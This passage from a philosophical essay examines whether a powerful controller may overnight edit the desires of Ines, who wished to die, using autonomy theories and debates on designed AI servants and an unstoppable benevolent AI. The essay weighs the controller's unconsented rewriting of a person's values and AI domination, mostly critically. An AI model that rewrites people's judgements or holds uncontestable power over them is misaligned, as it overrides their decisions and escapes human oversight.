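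Love is on Harman's list of defeaters, but Harman's explanation applies only to attachments formed after the choice, and the list should probably say so. Without that limit, the argument might seem to prove too much, since the ill Ines may recover and be glad to be alive because she loves her granddaughter. She already loved her granddaughter when she was ill, so it would have been reasonable for her to want to live for the girl's sake even then. If she remarries after recovering, she can be glad of her treatment for her husband's sake too, but that isn't what made the treatment right.

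In ordinary cases, Harman counts future gladness as a reason to act unless something defeats it. Howard thinks it is never a reason by itself, even in Harman's example of spending an evening working on a paper. If Harman could have spent that evening with an old friend instead, she would have been glad whichever she chose, so her gladness doesn't favor either choice. Howard's suspicion is the right starting point when a controller can make anybody glad of anything.

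Harman leaves open whether someone could reasonably regret a choice that was best for them. She considers torture but can't find a convincing case. Cowart's might be one, if the treatment really was best for him, since he objected to the agony it involved. Later regret would then be imperfect evidence too, and his continuing objection wouldn't prove that treatment had been bad for him, though he could still complain that nobody had his permission.

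The controller could also present a thousand people it has edited before, all delighted with the result. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, discusses a similar worry about asking parents whether to have children. Their testimony may be unreliable because they are thinking of how glad they are that their own children exist. The edited people are less reliable witnesses than parents, who can still express regret. If each edited person was certain to approve, their thousand approvals are no evidence in favor of the edit.

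### Having nothing to regret

A weaker claim is that Ines won't regret the edit. In an old internet forum argument about wireheading (stimulating the brain directly to produce constant bliss), one participant defended it by saying "you won't regret it". Another replied that the dead don't regret anything either, and nobody treats that as a point in favour of death. The first answered that wireheading isn't death.

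That is true, but it is a different argument. If bliss is better than death, the reason must be something in the blissful life, such as pleasure, since regret is absent from both. Likewise, Ines won't regret the edit, and she won't regret being released if the controller chooses that instead. Of the controller's three options, only refusal leaves somebody who might object. It would be strange to count that against refusal while treating the lack of objection after the other two as support for them.

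A defender of the edit could point out that the edited Ines is glad, while the dead Ines has no attitude at all. This difference may matter a great deal to whether her life is worth living. But the edit was certain to make her glad, so her gladness is no better as evidence about the edit than the silence that was certain to follow her death.

The forum participants also argued about a virus that would silently correct a gene behind addiction to smoking. The defender of wireheading would release it whether or not people were willing. A critic asked whether that included smokers who enjoyed smoking and didn't want to stop. Those smokers presumably wouldn't miss the craving once it was gone, but many wouldn't regret keeping it either. Others preferred a version that wasn't contagious, so that each smoker could decide.

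One of them also said they would stop a drunk friend from ending their life, unless they knew the friend had long held the same wish while sober. With a depressed friend, they would go by what the friend would have said before becoming ill. Neither rule depends on the friend being grateful later. Applied to Ines, these rules support treating her if she is ill, and listening to her if she has held the wish for decades with a clear mind.

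People who regret a mistake normally have a chance to correct it, or at least to warn others. Dworkin wanted a waiting period before suicide partly because death removes that chance. An edit that Ines can never regret also removes it, so the controller has just as much reason to wait, and to ask for her consent while she can still refuse.

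## Happy slaves and minds made willing to serve

Even if Ines's approval the next morning isn't consent, the desire she approves of could still be her own, and she could still be free when she acts on it. Philosophers have long discussed a similar problem about the happy slave, a person who is subject to another's power and content with it.

### Becoming free by wanting less

In his lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty" (1958), Isaiah Berlin began from the idea that people are free to the extent that nobody stops them from doing what they want. By this definition, a slave who wants to leave is unfree, but he becomes free if he stops wanting to leave, even though he is still a slave. Berlin thought this was absurd, and in 1969 he admitted that his own definition allowed it. He pointed out that, under it, he could make other people free by conditioning them out of the desires he had decided not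 to satisfy.

Berlin's revised view measures freedom by the options open to a person, whether or not the person wants them. It correctly counts the happy slave as unfree, because the slave still can't leave. But after editing Ines, the controller could promise to grant any future request she makes to die, at no risk, because it has made sure she won't ask. She would then have an option she would lack if the controller refused, even though it has already determined what she will choose.

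Hill (2012), in *Servility and self-respect*, first published in 1973, asks why servility should be a fault if servile people sacrifice only their own interests. One of his examples is a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and moves to a new city for his job. She forms few interests of her own and counts those as less important than his, and she is glad and proud to live this way. In *Self-respect reconsidered*, Hill (2012) restates his diagnosis that servile people either don't know that they are the equals of others or don't value that status enough.

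The wife is a hard case for theories of autonomy only if nobody is threatening her. In *Ghost-Written Lives*, Garnett therefore stipulates that she isn't afraid of violence or a ruinous divorce, and that she isn't making the best of bad options. She would defer even if she had every alternative, because she thinks deferring is right, whereas someone who hands a purse to a mugger faces an external problem and knows it.

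### Four tests of the edited Ines

Suppose the controller has edited the principled Ines, who had judged for decades that her life was complete and should end. She now wants to live. Theories of autonomy disagree about what would make this desire her own.

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that it depends on what she wants to want. One drug addict wishes that his craving had no power over him, while another is content to have it. Only the second identifies with his craving. If the controller gave Ines a desire to live and changed nothing else, she would resemble the reluctant addict, holding on to life while believing that she ought to let it go. If the controller also made her glad to have the desire, she would pass Frankfurt's test. He accepted such results because he held that it doesn't matter what causes a person to identify with a desire.

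John Christman thinks the causes do matter. In "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991), he proposes roughly that a desire is autonomous if the person would not resist the way it developed if she attended to it. She must also be reasonably rational and able to reflect without interference. Ines's edited desire would fail this test if she learned about the edit and was horrified. But the controller could also make her believe that a kind and well-informed controller may properly change people's minds. She would then have no objection when she heard the whole story.

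The condition about reflection would rule this out if the controller had made Ines unable to doubt it. However, the controller can leave her memory and reasoning intact and change only the values she reasons from. Asking how she came to accept such edits doesn't help either, because she came to accept them through another edit, and she accepts edits. Christman could reply that installing a value for this purpose interferes with reflection, however sharp her mind is. That seems right, but the test would then depend on what the controller did rather than on what Ines would accept.

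Alfred Mele's theory explicitly makes history matter in this way. *Against Willing Servitude* (Bales 2024) retells his story of two women in the same university department. Ann works extremely hard. Beth works less and is thriving in her own way until a dean hypnotises her into becoming Ann's psychological twin. A test based only on their present minds would give the same result for both women, yet it is natural to think that Ann is autonomous and that the dean has badly damaged Beth's autonomy.

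Ines could have the same kind of twin. In one history, a friend argues with her for ten years until her own judgement leads her to stop believing that a complete life should end. In another, the controller bypasses her judgement and puts her into exactly the same state overnight.

Mele distinguishes influences that merely cause a desire from those that compel it. Compulsion bypasses a person's capacities for controlling her own mental life and leaves her with a desire that she practically cannot shed. Even if the controller made the new desire easy to shed to avoid compelling Ines, she would still need a motive to shed it, and the edit has removed the obvious one. Bales similarly argues that minds with no contrary desires have nothing in them that would start such a change.

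Ketamine also bypasses a patient's control over her mental life. Mele's theory allows for treatment that a patient arranges for herself, because she then uses her own control to bring about the change. Treatment against her objections is harder to defend on this theory. A doctor might say that the depression bypassed her control first, so the treatment removes a compulsion rather than adding one. That may well be true of the ill Ines, but not of the principled Ines, who reached her view by thinking about it.

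In *Personal Autonomy in Society* (2006), Marina Oshana argues that people whose lives others can control are not autonomous, even if they are content and have thought carefully about their situation. By this standard, Ines is not autonomous whatever else the edit installs, because the controller could still edit her again.

But she also failed it before the edit, and she would fail it if the controller refused her request. Oshana's emphasis on power explains why Ines's situation is bad, but not what the edit adds to it. Suppose the controller destroys its equipment the next morning and gives up its authority. Nobody would then have power over Ines, but her desire to live would still come from the edit. Oshana also requires that people's choices be free of manipulation, so she needn't call Ines autonomous, but her reason would again be what the controller did overnight.

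Garnett explains in general terms why the inward-looking tests fail. If autonomy means rule by one's deepest self, it cannot exclude deference, because human psychology is so malleable that almost any attitude can become part of someone's deepest self. A philosopher who instead declares certain attitudes, such as servile ones, incompatible with autonomy has to explain why holding a bad value makes a person less self-governing, and not just mistaken. The controller makes the first problem worse, because it can decide which attitudes go deepest. Enoch makes a related complaint about theories that treat harmony among a person's desires as enough for autonomy.

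Garnett's own solution is to treat deference as a relation between people. The wife treats her husband's desires as weighty reasons to act, whatever those desires are. She may choose this life autonomously and still have less autonomy while living it. The edited Ines isn't deferential in this sense. If the controller changed its mind and wanted her dead, she would still want to live.

### Servants made from scratch

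In the debate about designed servants, the controller's counterpart is a designer who decides what a new mind will want. A willing servant is a mind made to want to serve, with no contrary desire. Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, argues that it is permissible to make such minds, even if they are persons with the same moral standing as humans.

Petersen says slavery means forcing people to work against their will, while a robot that loves doing laundry would be doing what it wants. Breeders have shaped retrievers to love fetching, and letting them fetch does them no wrong. Making a retriever much smarter wouldn't obviously change that. A human might find a life of laundry dreary, but a mind can be intelligent without sharing human tastes. If the robot later reasoned its way out of loving laundry, forcing it to continue would be slavery.

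Many people would find it repugnant to engineer humans who longed to do menial work, like the lower castes in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Petersen shares the reaction but finds it hard to justify in a way that also applies to robots. Petersen argues that someone designed to love doing laundry hasn't lost a better life, even if they miss higher pleasures such as art and philosophy, because a designer who had made a sculptor instead would have made somebody else. And if adding a modest but happy life made the world worse, then the birth of every dolphin would make it worse too.

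Mark Walker has argued that such a robot would still be a "happy slave". Petersen, in *Designing People to Serve*, quotes Walker's example of a robot nanny whose highest goal is to look after two particular children. Walker thinks the makers treat the nanny paternalistically and rob it of the ability to choose its own life plan. Petersen replies by imagining humans in the distant future to whom natural selection has given a much stronger love of art or of helping others. They would be no less free than we are. If a machine then assembled a molecular duplicate of one of them, the duplicate would have the same desires and the same ability to reflect on them, so it would be odd to call only the evolved person free.

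This reply is consistent with Petersen's concession that it is "uncontroversially wrong" to give an existing person servile desires that they would have opposed. If origins make no difference to freedom, then Beth is as free as Ann, and the edited Ines is as free as the Ines whose friend persuaded her. But we can still condemn the edit, because the controller may have wronged Ines as she was the night before. The duplicate, by contrast, has no earlier self whom the machine could have wronged. Even if the controller established that the edited Ines is perfectly free, the harder question of whether the edit wronged her earlier self would remain.

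Another critic of designed servants assumes for the sake of argument that the servants are autonomous and that everyone benefits, but still objects to their makers' attitude. The critic accuses the makers of manipulativeness, the vice of being too ready to steer other people's choices, because they set out to leave the servant only one realistic plan of life and disregard its capacity to weigh reasons.

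This objection applies to many minds besides servants. Designers who gave artificial workers a milder desire to work, and left them free to quit, would still be steering them. To avoid this completely, they might have to choose desires at random, which could create someone who enjoyed causing suffering. Even ruling out that desire would be somewhat manipulative. It would be better to accept, as people who make this objection generally do, that preventing serious harm can justify some manipulation.

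The objection is more serious when applied to the controller's act. Parents can explain things to a child and respond to what the child says, but designers can't consult a mind that doesn't exist yet. The controller could have consulted Ines, but it chose a method in which her reasons made no difference.

### Minds made to welcome their own death

In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) consider minds designed to give up their lives gladly, the reverse of what the controller does to Ines. One of their examples, from the novelist Douglas Adams, is a talking cow that wants nothing more than to be a restaurant's dish of the day and is offended when a diner orders salad.

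Schwitzgebel and Garza object that the cow's creators gave it too little self-respect, not that it is happy. They suppose that the cow has a person's intelligence and feelings, which would make it the diners' equal, yet it thinks its life matters less than their enjoyment of one meal. They propose that any AI with human moral standing should appreciate its own value. The same objection applies to an artificial soldier who has friends and plans for after the war, but whose makers ensured that it would give up its life to spare a human comrade even a small risk.

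They also describe a robot butler who adopts all his owner's tastes and opinions. If the owner irrationally prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the butler must have the same circular preferences. If the owner dies, the butler must suddenly reorganise everything he cares about, whereas if the butler died, the owner could mourn him and carry on. They doubt that a mind so dependent on someone else's desires can think seriously about what to value.

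A rule requiring self-respect might even support editing the ill Ines, because some wishes to die involve undervaluing one's own life. If she wants to die because she thinks she is a burden, like the ketamine patient with ovarian cancer, the controller could say that it was restoring her self-respect. The principled Ines thinks her life is complete, and people can think that about something they value highly. She doesn't believe that her life matters less than anyone else's.

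Schwitzgebel and Garza find another case more difficult. Sun Probe is a conscious spacecraft whose makers designed it for a scientific mission into the Sun that it cannot survive. It begins the mission as soon as it becomes conscious. It fully endorses the values its makers gave it, and the mission is worthwhile. Schwitzgebel and Garza suggest that the problem is how the probe acquired its desires. They compare it with Second Probe, which grows up with robot parents, goes to school, encounters other values and becomes a solar scientist. Second Probe ends up with almost the same mind and chooses the same mission, but they think its choice is more fully its own.

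So they also propose that a mind able to reflect on its values should have an extended opportunity to explore and change them. The principled Ines has had four centuries to do this, so her wish to die has a history like Second Probe's. The edit replaces it with a desire whose history is more like Sun Probe's. The new desire, to live, is much less alarming, but she has had less part in forming it than she had in forming her wish to die.

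The controller could reply that the edited Ines has centuries in which to reconsider. If the edit left her able to return to her old view, she would have an opportunity that Sun Probe never gets. This is a fair defence of some edits, but the opportunity is real only if the controller will let her change of mind stand. If Ines did reason her way back to her wish to die, the controller would have the same motive to edit her as before.

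### When someone already had the contrary wish

Bales argues that making willing servants would impair their autonomy, and that this is a strong though not always decisive reason against making them. Bales grants that the servants would enjoy their work, never have to do anything immoral and be free to leave at any time. They would have roughly human intelligence, but all their desires would be related to their servitude.

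The argument also relies on assumptions about autonomy that some philosophers reject. Bales assumes that a person's autonomy depends partly on their relations with other people and partly on how their desires arose. One part of the argument assumes that desiring certain things can make a person less autonomous. A follower of Frankfurt could reject all three assumptions.

If the assumptions hold, the servant's desires are flawed in two ways. They are derivative, because the servant wants to vacuum only because some human wants a clean room, and they exist because the servant's makers wanted someone to serve them. Bales thinks an outside influence impairs autonomy when it shows disrespect for the person's agency, as it does when makers aim that agency directly at their own wishes. Outside causes don't always impair autonomy, since physics and parents shape everyone. Retrievers don't show that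 such disrespectful influence is harmless, because they have many desires that are independent of what humans want, and most like to keep fetching after people want to stop throwing.

The complaint about derivative desires mostly doesn't apply to Ines, because she can enjoy her friends, food and underground rivers without asking what the controller wants. The complaint about disrespect does apply, since the controller treated her view of her own life as a fault to correct.

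Bales leaves out brainwashing that overwrites earlier desires, and stipulates that the servants want to serve from the moment they exist. Bales notes that training by machine learning might count as brainwashing if it changes desires that an AI system already has. Ines's case also falls outside the argument, because the controller replaced a settled wish she already had about her own life.

A defender of designed servants can say that the servant would otherwise never have existed, so creating it did not make it worse off. Bales replies that an act can be wrong without making anyone worse off. For example, it can be wrong for a husband to change his wife's restaurant order while she is away from the table because he thinks she should eat something healthier, even if the new meal is no worse for her. Bales also uses Gregory Kavka's example of a couple who have a child purely to sell it into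 slavery, which seems wrong even if the child's life is better than no life at all.

The controller can't use the defence about nonexistence, because Ines would have existed without the edit. We can therefore compare what the controller did to her with what would have happened otherwise. Her situation is closer to the restaurant case than to the creation of a servant, though far more is at stake.

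Overriding Ines's contrary wish seems to add to the wrong of editing her. Suppose the controller also edits her neighbour, who has never considered whether she wants to die, so that she will always love life. It has altered both minds without permission, but only Ines had made a decision about her death, and the controller took it away from her. In the case of the principled Ines, it also attacked a commitment central to who she is, which looks like a further wrong.

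A contrary desire doesn't always make the edit so much worse, however. If the ill Ines hated her wish to die, the edit may override her decision without going against anything she was committed to. Her attitude to the wish matters at least as much as her having it.

The controller also shouldn't be able to escape blame by acting earlier. Suppose it predicts that Ines will start wishing to die when she is 350, and edits her when she is 349 so that she never will. The edit doesn't override any decision of hers, because she hasn't made one. But if an edit were wrong only when it went against an existing wish, controllers would have a reason to predict such wishes and prevent them. Preventing a decision because one expects to dislike it also disrespects the person who would have made it. The early edit may be somewhat less bad, but not by enough to recommend it.

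The controller has wronged Ines in a way that nobody can wrong a person who doesn't exist yet, but it doesn't follow that editing her is worse overall than making a willing servant. The servant may have much less of a life of its own. Bales's servant has never cared about anything except service, while Ines lived by her own values for four centuries and may keep most of them after the edit. If she kept letters or a diary, she could find out what she used to think.

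### Living under a kindly master

A controller might have too much power even if it never edited anyone. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as saying that humans might survive only as long as computers allowed it, and with luck as their pets. The republican tradition in political philosophy, whose best-known living defender is Philip Pettit, offers an account of what would be wrong with this even if the computers were kind. On Pettit's account, you are dominated if someone can interfere arbitrarily in your choices, whether or not they ever do. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces it to track your interests as you understand them.

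By this standard, a superintelligent AI that nobody could stop would be our master even if it cared deeply about us. We would be like the pet of a kind owner, which may have the run of the house, but only as long as the owner allows it.

One reply is that the AI could ask people what they wanted and act only on their instructions, as a good civil servant does. Republicans answer that citizens must also be able to contest a decision and, in the last resort, remove the government. Another reply is that the AI's designers could guarantee that it never wanted to act against us. Republicans can say that we would still depend on its wishes, unless its design made acting against us impossible. Locking in its motives would also lock in any mistake about what is good for us.

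If the republican argument is right, we have to weigh the loss of freedom against the benefits, even if the AI never does anything that we resent. The benefits might still be worth that loss.

Like Oshana's test, this complaint concerns the controller's position and doesn't explain why the edit stands out from refusal or release. The republican emphasis on contesting decisions is more useful. If the controller refuses Ines, she can come back the next day with better arguments or with allies, but if it edits her, only a friend would be left to contest the decision on her behalf.

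Pettit also suggests an "eyeball test" for freedom, which is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. The test is useful because people can usually sense when someone has power over them. But an edit could remove that sense, so Ines might look straight at the controller and feel only affection, even though it had the same power over her as before.

Power over Ines can take better or worse forms, so the controller's power is open to complaint even if, as a defender might say, some party will always be more powerful than she is. If two independent bodies held the controller's two powers, the body that heard her request could not make it disappear. She would also have somewhere to object to a proposed edit, if she heard about it in time.

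### For whose sake the controller acts

The comparison with slavery fails in an important respect, because the controller may edit Ines entirely for her own sake, without wanting her work, her obedience or even her company. A slave, by contrast, serves a master's interests, the deferential wife serves her husband's, and the robot launderer washes its makers' clothes.

This removes part of the case against the edit. Petersen's concession concerned servile desires, and a desire to live isn't servile. Bales also suspects that a created being can be autonomous if its maker chose its goals with its flourishing in mind and left it substantial freedom to decide how to flourish. A controller that gave Ines a love of life and then left her alone could claim to have done something similar.

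But that suggestion concerns beings who had no earlier view about their goals, and Ines had one. The husband in the restaurant also acts for his wife's sake, so he isn't exploiting her, but he is still being paternalistic. Likewise, the controller's good motive means that it isn't using Ines, but we can still object that it replaced her judgement with its own.

The controller may also not be acting purely for Ines's sake. In the earlier scoring example, her survival was worth 5 points to the controller. Those points might represent the value of her life to her, but they might instead reflect a rule that counts every death against its record, the controller's pleasure in hearing her sing, or the good of the world as a whole. Acting for the good of the world wouldn't necessarily make the edit more acceptable, since Bales thinks that making beings as mere instruments of morality would impair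 their autonomy too.

One way to tell these motives apart is to ask what the controller would do if living on were clearly bad for Ines. If it would still award itself 5 points and edit her, it is keeping her alive for a purpose that isn't hers, and she resembles the willing servant even though she does no work. If it would award itself no points and let her die, slavery is the wrong comparison, because the controller is acting on a possibly mistaken judgement about what is good for her.

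## Adaptive preferences before and after the edit

After the edit, Ines wants the only thing that the controller would ever let her have. Philosophers have long distrusted this kind of fit between what people want and what they can get. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster retells the fable they usually start from, in which a fox that can't reach some grapes declares them sour. The fox stops wanting the grapes without having learned anything about how they taste.

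Elster calls a preference adaptive if a person has it because they believe some option is unavailable, and not because of how good or bad the options are. The change happens unconsciously. Elster contrasts this with character planning, in which a person sees that something is unavailable and deliberately learns to want other things. Character planning usually makes people think more highly of what they can have, whereas adaptive preference formation usually makes them think less of what they can't. Adaptive preference formation also tends to change preferences more than necessary. Elster thinks that it undermines autonomy and that character planning doesn't.

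Resignation can be mistaken for adaptation. Enoch distinguishes them with the example of a teenager who most wants to be a composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. She discovers that she will never compose well, and chooses philosophy. Her preferences needn't have changed, because she always preferred philosophy to law. They have adapted only if she now prefers philosophy to composing, and would choose it even if she had the talent of a great composer. Being content doesn't show that her preferences have adapted. Enoch mentions research in which people with permanent colostomies were happier than they had expected to be, but would still have preferred life without one.

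Suppose the controller had simply refused Ines's request for a century. If she had taken up gardening to pass the time but remained ready to accept release whenever it came, that would have been resignation. If she had persuaded herself that death was never worth wanting, she would have been like the fox. If she had recognised that the controller would never relent and looked for work that could make the coming centuries worth having, that would have been character planning.

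### Someone else does the adapting

The edited Ines would turn down release even if the controller offered it, so she has done more than resign herself. But the fox's preference changed because the fox believed the grapes were out of reach, and Ines had no such belief about death. She went to bed with her request pending, and for all she knew the controller would grant it in the morning. The controller had ruled out her death, and it then changed her wishes to match. By Elster's definition her new preference isn't adaptive, because her beliefs about her options don't explain it.

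The edit could just as well be called character planning, since someone deliberately shaped wants to match possibilities. But Ines wasn't the one who did it, and it matters why this should make a difference. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) considers three readings of Elster's contrast and finds fault with all of them.

Elster describes adaptation as a purely causal process, but deliberate planning has causes too. He also stresses that adaptation is unconscious, but most preferences form unconsciously, including the desire for food when one is hungry. The remaining way to distinguish the two is that a planner's higher-order desires shape her other wants, which fits Frankfurt's account. Colburn challenges this with Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife who doesn't want to wash the dishes but wants to be free of such disobedient wants. If she suppresses her reluctance,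 she brings a lower desire into line with a higher one, but the higher desire may itself be an adaptation to a society that offers independent women very little.

The edit reveals another gap in the reading that relies on consciousness. The controller planned the edit entirely consciously, but the person it changed was Ines. So character planning must have been acceptable because the same person planned the change and underwent it, or at least chose both.

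In a footnote, Colburn describes a person who tries to change her own preferences, fails, and goes to an expert in covert preference change. Colburn counts this as character planning because her decision to go to the expert was not covert, even if the expert's methods are. If Ines had asked the controller to remove her wish to die, she would be in the same position.

### Influence that has to stay hidden

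Colburn defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. A person isn't deciding for herself if the explanation of her commitments is covert, meaning that it would stop being the explanation if she found out about it. Her simply not knowing the explanation doesn't make it covert.

In the main example, from the philosopher Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. People in the audience come to want ice cream and think they want it because it is delicious. If one of them learns about the advertisements, she may find that she has good reasons of her own to want ice cream, which then explain her desire. Or she may disown the desire and be left with an unwanted craving. Either way, the advertisements can no longer fully explain a desire she sincerely holds. Similarly, the fox couldn't go on believing that the grapes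 were sour if it knew it believed this only because it couldn't reach them.

By this standard, the overnight edit undermines Ines's autonomy. At breakfast she says she wants to live because there is so much she hasn't seen, but the true explanation is the edit, which the controller hasn't told her about.

But the controller could announce the edit, telling Ines in the evening that it will remove her wish to die overnight and reminding her the next morning that it has done so. Many kinds of influence would fail if they were disclosed like this. Crisp thinks advertisers sell cosmetics by linking them to an unconscious desire for adventure, and points out that the link would look ridiculous if they stated it openly. The edit works just as well when Ines knows about it. She also doesn't have to react in either of the ways that Colburn describes. She can know that she wants to live because the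 controller changed her, be pleased that it did, and still want to live.

So the test gives no reason to object to an openly announced edit. Colburn needn't approve of the edit, because Colburn treats the absence of covert influence as necessary for independence and leaves open whether it is enough. Still, the announced edit seems only slightly better than the secret one, since the announcement gives Ines an evening to protest but no say in what happens.

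A later paper, *Autonomy and End of Life Decisions* (Colburn 2013), adds a condition that protects Ines better. A person's life must go according to her values, and she must be responsible for its doing so. A match produced by chance or "benevolent external management" isn't enough. The edited Ines values being alive and is alive, but if the controller would never let her die, she would be alive whatever she valued. A promise to grant any later request wouldn't change much, because the edit has already determined what she will choose.

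### Whether adaptation is the problem at all

Adaptation can be sensible. The teenager may have a better life if she comes to prefer philosophy even to composing, because it is painful to keep longing for the impossible. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes many preferences that are fully rational and worth pursuing. Bruckner separates good adaptive preferences from bad ones by whether the person endorses them.

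We can't choose between Ines's two wishes by asking which one she endorses, because the principled Ines endorsed her wish to die and the edited Ines endorses her wish to live. But Bruckner's defence concerns what a person has reason to do with a preference she already has, and it is sensible for that purpose. The edited Ines can reasonably go on living, and nobody should tell her that she must distrust her enjoyment of the morning or end her life out of loyalty to what she used to want. It doesn't follow that the controller acted reasonably in giving her the wish to live.

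Dale Dorsey goes further in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018), arguing that when an adaptive preference is troubling, something other than the adaptation explains why. The fox, for example, has a false belief about the grapes. If we objected to that belief, we would have said what was wrong without mentioning adaptation.

Two variations on Ines's case support Dorsey. In one, the treatment that has kept her alive is irreversible, so nobody can end her life. Over some decades, she stops wanting to die because she can't. This is a clear case of adaptation, but nobody has wronged her, and her friends would probably be relieved. In the other, the controller has agreed to let her die on Friday, but on Thursday a bored assistant edits her desires to see whether it can be done. Her preference wasn't adapting to the loss of an option, since death was still available to her. Yet she has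 at least as much reason to complain as the original Ines. The edit is therefore wrong for some reason other than its being an adaptation.

*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2021) replies to Dorsey that some adaptive preferences involve a distinctive error in reasoning, in which people change what the reasons behind the preference mean. The fox might keep saying that it likes only sweet fruit while changing what it counts as sweet. Most edits to Ines would involve no such error, because she wouldn't do any reasoning. But a subtle controller could make her commit it by leaving her belief that a complete life should end and changing her idea of completeness, so that no life counted as complete until the person living it had heard every piece of music ever written. She would still sincerely assert her old principle but would never act on it.

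That edit would be clever but unpleasant, though it seems unpleasant more because of the deceit than because of the faulty logic. We would mind much less if a friend had argued her into the same mistake in good faith.

The idea of adaptation is still useful even if Dorsey is right. When people are content without something they can't have, their contentment is poor evidence that they are better off without it. Enoch makes a related point about consent, which usually involves a comparison. Someone who picks the best of several bad options consents to that option over the others, but not to having only those options. Similarly, when the edited Ines chooses another day of life, she isn't approving the controller's decision to close off the alternative.

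### Preferences that an injustice has shaped

Enoch has a different explanation of why some adaptive preferences are troubling. In some communities, women eat too little so that their husbands and sons can eat more than they need. Even if one of these women wholeheartedly endorses doing this, her preference still seems less autonomous. Enoch attributes this to the preference's cause rather than its content, because a woman might make the same sacrifice out of pure love, in a place where nobody expected it, and then the preference could be her own. Enoch proposes that a preference lacks autonomy if an injustice to the person who holds it shaped it in the right way.

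Under this proposal, the fox's indifference to the grapes may be irrational, but that doesn't make it any less the fox's own, because nobody wronged the fox by growing the vine too high. If the fox had been entitled to the grapes and someone had taken them away, its new indifference would not be autonomous.

The proposal also explains why, for Enoch, a preference that someone has improved by unjust means still isn't fully autonomous. The edit seems to be exactly this kind of case. Even if wanting to live is much better for Ines than wanting to die, her new wish isn't fully autonomous if the controller gave it to her unjustly.

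Enoch's account starts from an injustice, so we can't use it to discover whether the edit was unjust. The controller can say that curing people of a wish to die is a kindness that violates no rights, and that Ines's new preference is therefore as much hers as any other. To avoid circularity, Enoch adds that the injustice can't consist in the very loss of autonomy it is supposed to explain. If our only complaint about the edit were that it gave Ines a wish that wasn't her own, we couldn't cite the edit's injustice to show that the wish wasn't her own.

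Enoch's account can avoid circularity because it allows an earlier violation of autonomy to explain a later lack of it. At midnight the controller violated Ines's sovereignty by overriding her decision about her own life. Her preference at breakfast fails to express her nonalienation, which is a different value, because that violation produced it. This explanation depends on the premise that the decision was hers to make, and anyone who denies the premise can reject the conclusion. The premise may be false for the ill Ines. If depression had made her unable to decide and the doctors treated her justly, her wish to live has no injustice in its history, and Enoch's account gives no reason to doubt that it is hers.

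The account also has trouble with the phrase "in the right way". Enoch imagines a kidnapper who locks someone up for years in a room that happens to contain a piano. The prisoner learns to love playing, and still loves it after release. An injustice caused this love, but only incidentally, so the love can be the prisoner's own. For a preference not to be the person's own, Enoch says, the injustice itself must help to shape it. Yet the same procedure would have produced the same wish to live if Ines had given permission, so the injustice of acting without it might look as incidental as the kidnapping. Enoch admits to having no full theory of such cases, and relies partly on our ability to recognise them. It might help that the kidnapper didn't care whether the prisoner came to like the piano, while the controller overrode Ines in order to give her this wish.

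On Enoch's view, how autonomous a preference is depends on how serious the injustice behind it was and how large a part that injustice played in forming it. A person can also make a preference her own later, perhaps by endorsing it once she understands where it came from, but the endorsement must not have the same kind of unjust origin. If the edit left Ines's other opinions alone, she could decide to keep the wish to live. It would then be hers, though she would still have a grievance. If the controller had also made her approve of edits, her approval couldn't make the wish hers, because it would have the same unjust origin.

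Enoch concludes that when an injustice has shaped a preference, one of the usual reasons for not interfering with choices based on it weakens or disappears. He calls this conclusion dangerous. It plainly doesn't allow the controller to override the edited Ines's wish to live and end her life in accordance with her old request, though someone applying it carelessly might think so because her wish lacks autonomy. Enoch insists that a lack of autonomy is never in itself a reason to interfere, that other reasons against interfering remain, and that sovereignty may be at stake even when nonalienation isn't. Ines has the final say on whether she lives today, regardless of how she came to want to live.

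### Whether the wish to die was adapted first

The argument so far assumes that Ines's original wish was the genuine one, but the controller can question this. It can say that if preferences that fit a person's circumstances are suspect, then being content to die is the most suspect of all, because until recently nobody had any choice about dying.

*Adaptation and Autonomy* (2013), a collection of essays edited by Räikkä and Varelius, covers this challenge as part of its discussion of adaptive preferences in decisions about ending life and enhancing human capacities. Bruckner contributed a chapter on extended lives. People say that death gives life its shape, that eighty or ninety years are enough, and that living for centuries would be tedious. But they have never had that option, so they may have adapted their preferences to what is available, like the fox who decides that the grapes he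 can't reach are sour.

Enoch's comparison helps here too. Someone who accepts dying because another healthy century isn't on offer, but would take it if it were, has no adaptive preference, whereas someone who would refuse it may have one. We could check by asking whether they have reasons about long life itself, such as those Bernard Williams gave, or only reasons not to mind missing it. If Bruckner's general defence is right, even an adaptive acceptance of death can be rational for a person who endorses it.

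The adaptive-preference challenge is weaker against Ines than against almost anyone else, because she had already lived four hundred years when she formed her wish to die. The controller could still say that the principled Ines borrowed her idea of a complete life from mortals. She grew up among people who had to believe that a life could be finished, because theirs soon would be, and she may have kept the belief after she no longer needed it. But an idea that began as a consolation can still be true, and she has had centuries to test this one against a long life.

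The challenge has more force for patients. Imagine a man on life support who has been eager to live. He learns that he could survive for several years, but that his mind will deteriorate until he no longer understands what is happening to him. The news devastates him, and through a process he isn't aware of, he comes to want to die and asks his doctor to stop the treatment. Doctors in most Western countries are allowed to do so if his request is autonomous, but one might doubt that it is.

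Much depends on what he prefers death to. If he prefers it to years of declining understanding, but would choose life if his mind could be saved, then he has picked the best option he has left. His preference changed because the news changed his prospects. If he now says that he never cared much for living anyway, he sounds more like the fox. The fact that the process was unconscious doesn't settle the question, for the reason Colburn gave about hunger. It would be more telling if he dropped the request after learning how he had come to make it.

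Khader writes in the same collection about gendered adaptive preferences at the end of life, where injustice complicates matters further. A woman might ask to die because she thinks she has become a burden on her family. If she lives where people expect women to put themselves last, her request may resemble the preference of the woman who goes hungry. Her request would then lack autonomy on Enoch's account, even if she meant it. But another woman there might have the same illness as her brother and want to die for the same reasons, and it would be unfair to doubt only her.

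### Colburn's paradox about decisions to die

Colburn sees little reason to believe that decisions to die are usually adaptive. Even so, the 2013 paper argues that most such decisions undermine the autonomy of the people who make them.

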